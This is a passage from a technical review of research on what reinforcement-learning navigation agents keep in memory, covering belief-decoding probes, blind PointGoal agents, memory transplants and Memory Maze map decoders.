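Suppose an agent can be on any of 64 squares along a corridor and tracks its square exactly by counting steps. It doesn't know whether the corridor is A or B, but an earlier sensor reading puts its belief in A at either 0.8 or 0.2, equally often. The full belief then carries 7 bits of information, 6 about the square and 1 about which corridor is more likely. A memory that has lost the sensor reading still has the 6 bits about the square, so it would score 86 per cent of the maximum with no information about which corridor is more likely.

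Most of Lambrechts and colleagues' tasks also don't require separate peaks. In the T-maze with random moves, an agent that has tried to walk right for 40 steps is most likely near square 28, with a standard deviation of about 4 squares. This uncertainty forms a single peak, and the sign still shows which way the treasure lies.

Varying Mountain Hike is the exception. After two forward moves, an agent that ignored its altitude readings could place itself in any of four areas around its starting point, one for each possible heading. Neighbouring areas are 0.28 units apart and each has a spread of about 0.07, so the belief has four distinct peaks. Altitude readings then change the weights of these peaks. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that an agent needs a belief about its heading to act optimally here. The return rose sharply as the mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

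This is suggestive, but the estimate covers the whole belief. In the tasks with particles, the estimator also compresses each set of particles into 16 learned numbers before comparing it with the memory. Training favours the features of the belief that are easiest to match, which might be the average position and the overall spread. The maximum possible information is also unknown in a continuous task, so 4.5 bits could be a large or small share of it. A more direct test would decode the probability of each of the four headings from the memory during the first few moves and compare these probabilities with the particle filter's.

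### Acting well with an untidy memory

Kuo and colleagues compared agents whose memory learns only from reward with agents whose memory learns to predict the next observation and reward. In the predictive agents, reward trains only the layers that choose actions. Both kinds have a recurrent layer followed by a narrow layer, the bottleneck, whose output is used to choose actions.

Three of their six kinds of task hide the position of something other than the agent, but none hides the agent's own position. Two of the three are versions of the tiger problem, and in one version the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step. In the third, the cart task, the agent sees where it is on a track and has to infer from noisy rewards whether the goal is at +1 or −1. The ideal belief therefore has two peaks at known places, and only their weights change. The other three kinds of task are gambling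 problems with no spatial component.

Kuo and colleagues mapped the bottleneck to the ideal belief and the ideal belief back to the bottleneck. The mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

| Task | Memory to belief, reward only | Memory to belief, predictive | Belief to memory, reward only | Belief to memory, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 80% accurate sounds | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
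| Moving tiger, 80% accurate sounds | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.5 | 13.2 |

In these two Tiger tasks, the belief can be decoded at least as well from the reward-trained agents as from the predictive ones. An error of 0.08 in the table corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 in the probability that the tiger is on the left. So reward alone can produce a memory from which a decoder recovers the weights of two hypotheses. But the reward-trained memory is not compact, since it also varies between histories that should lead to the same belief. Part of the gap in the last two columns could simply reflect larger activations in the reward-trained memory, because larger activations also increase a plain squared error.

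The cart task gives a different result. Both kinds of agent came close to the optimal return, but the typical error in the decoded probability was 0.15 for the reward-trained bottleneck and 0.05 for the predictive one. The typical error for the reward-trained agent's recurrent layer was 0.08, so the network still held information about the weights, but it was less accurate in the layer that feeds the actions. This fits the idea that training by reward preserves only as much precision as the actions need.

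Kuo and colleagues found that untrained recurrent layers could also be mapped to the belief with little error, so a good score for a recurrent layer doesn't by itself show that training produced the belief. A random network can give each history its own memory state, and a flexible decoder can then infer the belief from that state. To attribute the belief to training by reward, researchers need to show that it can be decoded more accurately from the trained memory than from an untrained one, or that training makes it accessible to a simpler decoder.

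In harder tasks, the difference also showed in behaviour. When sounds were only 70 per cent accurate and the tiger could move, only the predictive agents came close to the optimal return. This version requires a precise belief. If b is the belief that the tiger is on the left, the possibility that it has moved changes b to 0.1 + 0.8b before the next sound. Five sounds in a row from the same side raise the belief that the tiger is there to 0.70, 0.82, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 100, opening the other door has a positive expected reward only when the belief is above 0.91. If the tiger stays put, three sounds are enough. When it can move, a simple count of left and right sounds no longer determines the belief, so the memory has to discount old sounds at the right rate.

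Another task, the oracle bandit, has ten ordinary arms, one of which gives a reward of 5 while the others give 1. An eleventh arm gives less than any of these on average, but the size of its reward shows which arm gives 5. The reward-trained agent learned to pull the eleventh arm at the start but did not use this information consistently, and only the predictive agent learned the optimal policy.

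Kuo and colleagues also trained the predictive agents' memory with the reward signal and the predictive loss together. This did not bring the memory closer to the ideal belief, so they attribute most of the improvement to prediction. The result suggests that adding a predictive objective would make a navigation agent's belief easier to decode, but confirming this would require an experiment that hides the agent's own pose.

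### Recent probes in mazes

Probes of reward-trained agents often target the information that determines a turn. *ALER* (2026) applies them to an agent in several T-mazes. In one maze, where a rule inverts the meaning of the cue, a probe decoded the initial cue, the rule and the required turn from the agent's internal state with perfect accuracy. When three rules applied together, accuracy was 0.98 for the cue but 0.70 and 0.64 for markers of two of the rules. All of these quantities affect reward, so decoding them does not show that the agent would also distinguish between places when doing so has no effect on reward.

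*ALER* probes the agent's memory in long corridors where the cue is visible only at the start. It fits one set of probes separately at each of several positions, and it fits another set at the start and applies it unchanged further along. If the separately fitted probes succeed and the unchanged ones fail, the memory still contains the cue but encodes it differently. The same comparison could show whether an agent has lost a location hypothesis or only encodes it differently after moving.

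In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), a GRU agent keeps its memory across repeated attempts at a 10-by-10 maze, seeing only a 3-by-3 patch at a time. It returns to the start when it reaches the goal or runs out of time, and training rewards a short path on the last attempt. Evolution strategies train the network by making random changes and favouring those that improve performance. This method needs no value estimates, so training puts less pressure on the agent to distinguish squares than Q-learning does.

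*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) uses a similar reset and finds that agents take shorter paths once they have explored. It also cautions that reaching the goal quickly does not show whether an agent encodes spatial relations or relies on memorised patterns.

### Do neural navigators lose the other peaks?

In *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments*, Quilter, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that neural approximations of the belief often miss its separate peaks and settle on the most probable state or use a single sample. They propose BeliefDiffusion, which generates several possible maps of the agent's surroundings and plans across them. The agent is uncertain about the layout but does not need to work out its pose, because it observes its orientation and its position relative to the goal,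 much as it would with GPS and a compass.

BeliefDiffusion generates ten local maps from the agent's past observations and finds a route through each. It combines the maps into one, marking a cell as blocked if enough of them show an obstacle there, and uses the combined map to choose among the routes. The process repeats after the agent reaches the next waypoint.

Quilter and colleagues tested the method in 2,000 episodes on 100 new maps. They measured how often the agent reached the goal within 200 steps, and a second score that also takes the length of its path into account:

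| Method | Success rate | Success weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| Generated trajectories instead of maps | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| One predicted map, trained on squared error | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| BeliefDiffusion, one map | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| LSTM trained by reward | 45.5% | 35.5% |
| BeliefDiffusion, ten maps | 47.3% | 37.0% |

The clearest evidence that alternative layouts are lost comes from the network that predicts a single map. Its example maps lack the passages typical of the real ones, as we'd expect when squared error makes a network average over several possible layouts. Considering several layouts helps this planner, which did better with ten generated maps than with one. Using fifteen maps brought no further improvement.

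Neither result shows that the reward-trained LSTM had lost any peaks. Quilter and colleagues compared its navigation but did not decode its memory, so the loss is only inferred from performance, and the inference is weak. If the episodes are independent, the 1.8-percentage-point gap in success rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. The LSTM also did much better than BeliefDiffusion with one map, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if keeping a single layout were its main limitation.

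BeliefDiffusion needed 10 million steps of recorded data, while the LSTM needed 500 million steps of interaction. But BeliefDiffusion's training data included the true maps, which the LSTM never received. The advantage could come from this extra supervision, from explicit planning or from the multimodal belief, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

### Giving the policy a complete belief

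Researchers can remove the inference problem by giving the agent a belief that already contains every peak. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) did this with particle filters in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. They kept the filter and the learning algorithm the same across eight tasks and varied only how an encoder compressed the particles into a vector for the policy.

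To preserve what a mean and covariance lose, one of the encoders that Gupta and colleagues tested gives extra weight to particles on one side before taking their mean:

m(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ exp(t xᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ exp(t xᵢ)

A belief split evenly between corridors at 0 and 4 m has a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. At t = 1, its weighted mean is 3.93 m, because it can't go beyond the farther corridor, whereas a Gaussian belief with the same mean and standard deviation gives 6 m. A few such values therefore let a policy distinguish the two shapes without receiving every particle.

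This encoding and several networks that pool over particles worked reliably when trained only by reward. A more complex attention-based encoder gave the best results, but it had first been trained on another objective. Training an encoder to reconstruct the belief helped only in some cases, and an encoder that did this well was not necessarily good for control. Training the encoder to predict a task-relevant quantity often helped more, but could do harm when it discarded uncertainty that the agent needed to decide whether to gather information.

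## Maps decoded from blind agents

Quilter and colleagues' agent always knew its position and was uncertain only about the layout around it. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies a more extreme case, in which the agent has no sensor that shows it the layout. Its only sensor gives its exact position and heading relative to the start of the episode. These agents therefore always know where they are within an episode, and any uncertainty decoded from their memories is about the layout of the house.

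In PointGoal navigation, the agent must reach a point given by its coordinates, such as 5 m north and 2 m west of the start. The houses are 3D scans of real buildings. The agent is a cylinder 20 cm wide that can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops less than 20 cm from the goal within 2,000 steps. It has no camera or sense of touch, but at each step it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading, its previous action, and a signal that it is close to the goal.

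An LSTM with three layers of 512 units chooses the actions. Each unit carries two values, so the memory is a vector of 3,072 numbers, which starts afresh in every episode. If d is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal, the reward for a move is

r = d(before) − d(after) − 0.001

and stopping at the goal earns 2.5. The shortest path goes around walls, so during training the reward contains information about the layout that the sensor doesn't provide. In the test houses the agent gets no reward. It can rely only on what it learned about houses in general and on what it finds out during the episode.

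A blind agent learns about its surroundings by moving. If a step forward changes its position by 25 cm, the floor ahead was free, and if the change is smaller, something was in the way. Two houses produce the same history if they have the same free and blocked floor everywhere the agent has tried to move, so the aliasing in this task is between layouts. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each layout that fits the moves and collisions so far.

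### Navigating by bumping into walls

Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent in 483 houses for about 2 billion steps and tested it in 18 new ones. It reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of 1,008 episodes, with a path efficiency of 62.9 per cent. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, or zero if the episode fails. An agent that walks 16 m when the shortest path is 10 m scores 62.5 per cent. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, had about the same success rate but an efficiency of 83.0 per cent.

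The Bug algorithm heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows it. Wijmans and colleagues compared their trained agent with a version in which an oracle chooses whether to go left or right at each wall. This version always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46 per cent. The trained agent also spends most of its time near walls, but it must be doing something more efficient than following them with well-chosen turns.

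Wall-following seems to be a response to the unknown layout. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same network in a single house, with coordinates fixed to the building, it learned the shortest paths and did not follow walls. It succeeded in every episode in that house and in none elsewhere. But this comparison changes both the number of houses and the coordinates. Training in one house with coordinates relative to a random start would keep the layout known but leave the agent's position in it unknown, which is the localisation problem that Kanitscheider and Fiete studied in a familiar room.

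A linear decoder can predict from the agent's memory whether the last action ended in a collision, with 98 per cent accuracy on new data. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, although always giving the more common answer might score higher. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers are enough for 96 per cent. To detect a collision, the network has to compare its new position with the previous one, which is no longer in its input. The result thus shows that the agent detects each piece of evidence about the layout when it arrives, but not whether it keeps that evidence.

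### How far back the memory reaches

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of its past a blind agent needs to remember. Before each move, they erased the agent's memory and rebuilt it from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agent covers 89 m on average.

The agent receives its exact position at every step, so it doesn't need those 1,000 steps to determine its position. When they disappear, it must lose other information, such as which ways it has already tried. That information could be a map or a simpler record, such as that the agent is going round an obstacle with the wall on its left.

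The figure of 1,000 steps is also inexact, because the test starts the agent's memory in the middle of a walk, whereas in training it always started at the beginning of an episode. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory length. These did better at each length than the original agent with its memory cut, but even 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, did not match an unlimited memory. So the agent does benefit from old information, though how old is uncertain.

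### Giving one agent's memory to another

In one experiment, Wijmans and colleagues gave one agent's memory to another. The first agent walks from a start S to a goal T. A second agent, with the same sensor and the same type of network, then starts at S with the first agent's final memory instead of the usual empty one, and also has to reach T. They trained the second agent for this task in the training houses and tested it in new ones, without ever changing the first agent. Any information the second agent has about a test house at the start must come from the first agent's memory.

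The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. In one of two control groups, the second agent started with a memory of zeros, and in the other it received the memory of a network with random weights that Wijmans and colleagues had led along the first agent's path.

| Memory at the start | Path efficiency | Detour removal, S to T | Detour removal, T to S |
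|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | about 72% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Untrained network's | about 72% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Trained agent's | 85.0% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The memory contributes the 13 points between the last row and the controls, not the 22 points between the two agents. When testing the second agent, Wijmans and colleagues had to leave out the episodes in which the first agent never reached the goal. Those episodes count as zero in the first agent's average. Without them, its efficiency would be 62.9 / 0.951, or about 66 per cent. The second agent does better than that even with an empty memory. It starts with the heading that the first agent had on arrival, which might provide a little information about the route, although Wijmans and colleagues consider this heading uninformative for the trip from S to T.

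Much of the gain comes from leaving out the first agent's detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, Wijmans and colleagues marked by hand every part of the first agent's path that roughly formed a loop. They found at least one such detour in 62 per cent of the episodes, and the detours averaged 101 steps. The last two columns of the table show how much farther the first agent's path strays from the second's than the second's strays from the first's. This difference is large when only the first path contains detours.

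A map decoder can find information that no navigator could use. The transplant shows that a second agent of the same kind can use the first agent's memory to take shorter routes, even though the first agent's training never rewarded it for remembering anything after arrival. But the second agent is also a kind of decoder, one that outputs moves, and billions of training steps may have taught it to extract information that the first agent never used. The evidence that the first agent relies on its older memories comes from the memory-length test.

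Changing an agent's own memory tests more directly whether the agent uses the information in it. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* does this with its maze agents. It looks for the directions in the memory that correlate best with the shape of the agents' paths, and the ten best all have correlations above 0.8. Disturbing those directions doubled path length and halved the success rate. This shows that the agents need these directions to navigate, but not that the directions contain a map.

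The transplanted memory works equally well for the trip back from T to S, so it isn't just a list of actions to repeat. It could still be a route rather than a map, because a short list of turning points, with the loops cut out, would work in both directions. Wijmans and colleagues point out, however, that the second agent crosses floor that the first never visited. In episodes where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent's path averaged 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first agent's path on the way to T, and 0.55 m on the way back. But these distances are only about one and a half to three times the width of the agent's body, and an agent that knows the turning points and has learned to cut corners could also produce them.

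Testing with a new goal off the first agent's route would distinguish a map from a route more clearly. Neuroscientists who follow O'Keefe and Nadel's definition of a cognitive map have a stricter requirement, that an animal can reach a goal from any place without being told where it starts. Wijmans and colleagues say their results don't meet this definition, and they use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as shortcuts.

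In one variation the second agent does become unsure of its position. Wijmans and colleagues switched off its position sensor, leaving it with only the transplanted memory and its previous actions. Every action has a fixed result unless something is in the way, so the agent can track its position by counting steps. But without the sensor it can't detect a collision. After a step forward beside a wall, it may have moved 25 cm or not at all, and a good belief would include both possibilities. The agent often completed trips of up to 5 m, and did better on the way back, where it could begin by turning round and walking straight ahead. This shows that the memory supports some dead reckoning. A decoder trained on the second agent's position could have shown whether it tracked both possibilities after an undetected collision.

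*Learning with a Mole* (2023) turns the transplant into a training method. It trains a sighted agent's representation by having a blind helper navigate using only that representation. If the helper could see, it could navigate by sight instead. Because this training is designed to make the representation useful for navigation, we can't use it to determine whether a useful map would have arisen without the helper.

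### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw the floor plan. It takes the 3,072 numbers in the agent's final memory and outputs, for each cell of a 96-by-96 grid, a score for whether the agent could stand there. The decoder makes predictions only within 2.5 m of places the agent reached, but most of that area still has to be inferred. On a straight walk, the agent's body sweeps a strip 0.2 m wide through a band 5 m wide, so it has tested about 4 per cent of the band.

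They score the decoded maps by intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. In houses new to both the agent and the decoder, the average score was 32.5 per cent for the trained agent's memory and 12.5 per cent for the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. If the true and predicted regions are the same size, a score of 32.5 per cent means they share about half their cells, and 12.5 per cent means they share a little over a fifth. The decoded maps are therefore rough on average, though some are much better. The difference between the two memories is far too large to be due to chance.

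The untrained network does badly in this test, whereas a flexible decoder could recover the belief quite accurately from the memories of Kuo and colleagues' untrained networks. Episodes in this test last hundreds of steps, so a random network probably loses much of the path or scrambles it too much for the decoder.

The decoder also learns how houses are laid out. When the agent has walked close to one wall, the decoder often draws a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor, although the agent can't see the second wall and may never have touched it. Suppose that the memory records only 6 m of wall on the left, and that 80 per cent of such walls in the training houses have a parallel wall across a corridor. The decoder will then learn to give the second wall a probability of 0.8, whether or not the agent expects it. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder can't predict places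 the agent never visited from the memory alone, and also needs knowledge of how houses are built.

The untrained control doesn't remove the effect of what the decoder learned about houses. Both decoders trained on the same houses, so both could learn that corridors have two walls. But a decoder can only apply that rule if the memory encodes where the first wall is. The 20-point advantage therefore reflects both the information in the trained memory and the decoder's knowledge of houses.

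To find out where the second wall comes from, a researcher could put the frozen agent in buildings with wider corridors, train a new decoder there, and look at walks in which the agent touched only one wall. Because the agent's weights haven't changed, it can't have learned about wider corridors, so if the second wall moves outwards in the decoded map, its position comes from the decoder. The researcher could also train a decoder on the agent's recorded path instead of its memory. If that decoder scored no better than 32.5 per cent, the memory would seem to have kept most of the information about the house that the path contains.

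The decoder's scores also aren't probabilities that a cell is free. Blocked and free cells are unequally common, and to compensate, Wijmans and colleagues used a loss that counts errors on blocked cells three times as heavily as errors on free ones. The loss also gives less weight to cells that the decoder already gets right with confidence. For a cell that is free with probability p, the output f that minimises it is the one with the lowest value of

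−0.25 p (1 − f)² log f − 0.75 (1 − p) f² log(1 − f)

When p is 0.5, the best f is about 0.4, and when p is 0.9, it is about 0.6. The best f exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.75. A grey patch in the decoded map may therefore be a cell that is probably free. This does no harm when drawing a recognisable floor plan, but the scores would have to be recalibrated before the map could be used to measure the agent's uncertainty.

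### Two doors with the same cell values

Even perfectly calibrated cells would leave out how an agent's beliefs about different parts of the layout depend on each other. Suppose two doors lead from a hall towards the goal. In one building, exactly one door is open, and the agent doesn't know which. In another, each door is open with probability 1/2, independently of the other.

| Layout | Exactly one door open | Independent doors |
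|---|---|---|
| Left open, right closed | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Left closed, right open | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both open | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both closed | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Left door open, in total** | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| **Right door open, in total** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

A map with one value per cell shows 0.5 at both doors in both buildings, even though the beliefs differ. The belief about the first building covers two possible layouts and has 1 bit of entropy, while the belief about the second covers four and has 2 bits.

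The difference can determine what the agent should do. Suppose it finds the left door closed. From there, the goal is 6 m away through the right door and 10 m away by another route that is always open. If the agent tries the right door and finds that closed too, it walks 18 m in total from the left door. The agent should take the right door if exactly one door is open, since it must be that one. If the doors are independent, the right door is still open with probability 0.5, so trying it means walking 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 18 = 12 m on average, and the 10 m route is better.

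A better decoder trained with the same loss wouldn't help, because the loss adds up a separate penalty for each cell. It is lowest when each cell's value is right on its own, regardless of how the cells depend on each other. Wijmans and colleagues' map therefore can't show whether a blind agent that reaches a wall considers two complete floor plans or is only unsure about many separate cells.

A decoder could recover the dependence by predicting the left door from the memory, then the right door from the memory and the true state of the left door. If the left door is closed, the predicted probability that the right door is open should be 1 in the first building and 0.5 in the second. The test houses would have to include both types of building, with an earlier clue to which type the agent is in. If every house had exactly one open door, the decoder itself could learn that rule and apply it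 even when the agent's memory was empty.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes a grid world from the activations of a language-model agent. Its non-linear decoder labels about 70 per cent of cells correctly and usually finds the agent's true cell, but it also marks several neighbouring cells as containing the agent. There is only one agent, so such a map must be wrong, but a decoder that treats each cell separately can still produce it. The marks might reflect a blurred position in the model's activations, or two or three distinct hypotheses about where the agent is. A softmax over all the cells would at least have made their probabilities of containing the agent sum to 1.

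### Detours that leave little trace

The blind agents' memories record only part of an episode. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m, against 3.2 m for decoders given a memory from a different episode. Errors were larger when the agent had been on a detour. Another decoder, which produced a map of all the places the agent had visited, was also less confident about detours than about the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets detours.

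This fits the argument that training by reward preserves what is useful for later reward, since the exact course of a detour rarely matters once the agent is back on course. But the decoders' results may overstate how well the memory preserves the rest of the route. The memory encodes the agent's present position relative to the start, and a decoder could use that to estimate a more or less direct route. This estimate would be close on direct stretches and wrong on detours, even if the memory contained no past positions. A decoder given only the present position, the goal and the number of steps would show how much of the difference in accuracy this explains.

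The memory also probably keeps some consequences of a detour. In the transplant, the second agent avoids detours far more often than an agent that starts with an empty memory. If the first agent's memory held no trace of a dead end or of the way that worked instead, the second agent would be as likely to walk into it as the agent with an empty memory. The memory could keep the blocked passage, or the better way past it, while losing the path by which the agent found out. A decoder trained on the map could detect this if researchers scored it separately on the dead ends, but one trained on past positions can't.

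Wijmans and colleagues also decoded the agent's future positions. Their decoder does better than chance ten steps ahead. Further ahead, its error relative to the distance moved is worse than chance, because it goes badly wrong whenever the agent later has to turn back. They explain that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not have taken a path if it had information that the path was blocked. An ideal observer at the entrance to such a passage would assign some probability to going through and some to coming back. The decoder outputs a single position, so it could not express both possibilities even if the agent's memory represented them. A decoder that outputs several weighted positions could be applied to episodes that reach the same kind of passage, to test whether the agent's memory represents the possibility of having to turn back.

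How far into the past or future an agent's position can be decoded depends on the agent's habits as well as its memory. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used only linear decoders to decode positions 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from the memory of agents in an open arena. Those agents often returned to the arena's origin, and regular returns make their future positions easier to predict.

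### From an exact sensor to a noisy one

Wijmans and colleagues list several limits of their study. Houses have a regular structure, so the results may not carry over to something like a drone in a forest. Episodes are short, and the agent keeps no memory between them. They do not explain how the network builds its map, and the same decoding gave mixed results for agents with a depth camera. They also did not study actuation noise, in which an action moves the agent by a slightly different amount each time.

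Actuation noise alone would not make these agents unsure of their position, because the sensor would still measure where they ended up. It would make collisions harder to recognise, since a 20 cm move could be either a collision or a weak step. The agent can lose its place only if the sensor itself is noisy. If the sensor measured each step with an independent error of 1 cm, the position would be off by about 32 cm (1 cm × √1,000) after 1,000 steps, which is more than the 20 cm within which the agent has to stop. Heading errors have a larger effect. With half a degree of error per turn, the heading would be off by about 11 degrees after 500 turns, and a 10 m walk would then end almost 2 m from the agent's estimated position.

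An agent with such a sensor would be unsure of both its position and the layout, which is the SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) problem. Kanitscheider and Fiete's networks received noisy movement signals and wall contacts, but their training used true positions, so the results can't show what training on reward alone would produce.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the blind-agent study with a noisy sensor, or an independent replication of the transplant. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, with a real robot that estimates its movements from its wheels but can also see. *ProDapt* (2025) plans a robot's movements from its internal sensors alone, an approach the paper describes as conceptually similar to the earlier blind LSTM agents. It replaces the LSTM with a diffusion model and aims to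 complete tasks, not to find out what a memory contains.

Noise could change the strategy that an agent learns as well as blur its map. *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up* (2024) describes simple sighted agents that learn to reach a target without a map and without perceiving distance, although Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation. Some of these sighted agents follow a series of straight segments, guided by how the walls look from certain angles. Others loop and turn, drifting towards the target on average. Noise in the visual angle disrupted the agents that used straight segments but hardly affected those that looped. A blind agent trained with a poor position sensor might likewise learn a robust habit, such as keeping to one wall until it is near the goal, and have less use for a map of the house.

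## Maps and positions decoded from agents that can see

A blind agent has to remember where it hit a wall, because otherwise it can find the wall again only by walking into it. An agent with a camera can see the wall, so its memory may contain less about the layout than a blind agent's, even if it navigates better.

Wijmans and colleagues looked for a floor plan in the memory of an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surfaces in view. They could not repeat the memory transplant, because sighted agents already navigate so well that a second agent would have had little to gain. That left the map decoder, which gave conflicting results:

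| Memory | Intersection over union | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent's | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network's | 42.9% | 53.1% |

By one score the untrained memory is slightly better, and by the other it is clearly worse.

### How two scores can disagree about the same maps

Intersection over union measures how far the true and predicted free regions overlap. Balanced accuracy takes the share of free cells that the decoder labels correctly and the share of blocked cells that it labels correctly, and averages the two. Suppose 40 of 100 cells are free. One decoder marks nearly everything as free, and another is more selective:

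| | Generous map | Selective map |
|---|---|---|
| Free cells marked free | 38 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Blocked cells marked free | 53 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Intersection over union | 38 / 93 = 41% | 24 / 62 = 39% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53% | 62% |

The map that marks more cells as free scores higher on overlap because it misses hardly any free floor, although it finds almost none of the walls. Marking every cell as free would score 40 per cent on overlap but only 50 per cent on balanced accuracy, which is chance level. The two real decoders may have differed in the same way, depending on how much of the area was free.

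Balanced accuracy is the better guide here, since a decoder can't raise it by giving every cell the same label. By that measure, the trained memory contains a little information about the layout. Even this could come from the last depth image, which shows part of the area that the decoder has to predict. The sighted agent's overlap of 40.1 per cent can't be compared directly with the blind agent's 32.5 per cent, because the two tests used different sets of buildings.

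Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't settle whether sighted agents keep a metric map. They suspect that maps emerge only when a task has no easier solution, and vision may offer one. They also suggest that a sighted agent could keep something sparser, such as a topological graph, which records places and the connections between them but not the shape of each room. For a hall with four rooms, a graph of five places and four connections would be enough to find the way back, because the agent could see the walls through its camera. A decoder that outputs a grid map would do badly on such a memory. A researcher could look for a graph by decoding whether a direct passage connects two visited places.

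A navigator can also steer when a linear decoder cannot recover coordinates from its internal state. In *LCLA* (2026), a student network learns to predict the internal vector of a teacher that has privileged information about the geometry. Linear decoders recovered the goal's relative position perfectly from the teacher's vector, but almost none of it from the student's. Yet the same action layers chose the same steering direction from either vector 84.3 per cent of the time. A stronger decoder might have found the geometry in the student's vector.

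### Walls and objects in Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces Memory Maze, a standard test of what sighted agents remember. Each episode has a new maze layout with coloured objects placed in it. The small version has 9 by 9 cells and three objects, and the large one has 15 by 15 cells and six objects. The agent sees the maze in first person, with a coloured border around its view, and earns a reward each time it reaches the object that matches the border's current colour. It visits the same objects repeatedly, so it benefits from remembering where they are and how the rooms connect.

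For the decoding test, a scripted program moved to random points in the mazes and recorded 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps for each maze size. Every network trained on the images and actions from these same trajectories, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the comparison. Pasukonis and colleagues then froze the networks and trained a decoder with four hidden layers to predict either the wall layout or the objects' positions relative to the agent.

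The decoder also receives the agent's true pose (its position and heading). The target layout uses fixed maze coordinates, which the agent can't work out from its views alone. If its memory records a wall two cells ahead, the decoder needs the true pose to place that wall on the grid. This is fair for a test of the map, but the scores don't show whether the memory contains the agent's pose. An agent that confused two similar rooms might still have a good record of both, and the decoder could use the true pose to identify which one the agent was in.

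The main networks are versions of the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which the Dreamer agent uses to predict its surroundings. One version starts each stretch of 48 training steps with an empty memory, while the other carries its memory over from the previous stretch. A third network compresses each image separately and combines the results with a GRU, also carrying its memory over. The scores come from the second half of each test walk:

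| What the decoder receives | Walls, small maze | Walls, large maze | Objects, small maze | Objects, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant answer) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current view only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM, memory reset in training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| GRU, memory carried over | 90.0% | 80.2% | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| RSSM, memory carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
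| GRU trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The wall scores are accuracies, and the object scores are mean squared errors, for which lower is better. In the small maze, wall predictions from the best memory are wrong for about 5 of 81 cells, compared with 13 for predictions from the current view alone. In the large maze, memory barely helps, with 44 of 225 cells wrong compared with 48. Memory improves the object scores more clearly in both mazes.

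In the last row, the decoder's errors also train the memory. This reduces the number of wrong cells in the large maze to 26, so a GRU can store much more of the layout than it does when it learns only to predict images. An untrained RSSM did little better than the constant answer, so the decoder was probably not reconstructing the maze from a random record of the past.

A related experiment suggests that the missing information would have been useful. Pasukonis and colleagues trained Dreamer agents to collect objects, and in one version they also trained the memory to reduce the object decoder's errors. In a maze of 11 by 11 cells, this raised the average number of objects reached per episode from 31.4 to 44.5. In the largest maze, an agent called IMPALA reached an average of 17.7 objects, compared with 5.6 for the best standard Dreamer agent. IMPALA doesn't learn to predict images, and the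 researchers speculate that it remembers relevant things for longer because it ignores the rest. This fits the argument that training on reward preserves useful information, but they decoded only the image-predicting networks, so they could not compare IMPALA's memory with Dreamer's.

None of these scores measures uncertainty. The wall decoder outputs a probability for each cell, but accuracy doesn't depend on how confident each prediction is. For the objects, a mean squared error of 9 could mean that every estimate is three cells off, or that three in four are exact and the fourth is six cells off. The test also leaves out the first 500 steps because the agent can't yet know the whole maze, but that is when a good belief would be spread over many layouts. The recorded trajectories include the true layouts and poses, so researchers could score the wall probabilities for calibration over the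 whole walk without collecting new data.

### A robot in a real building

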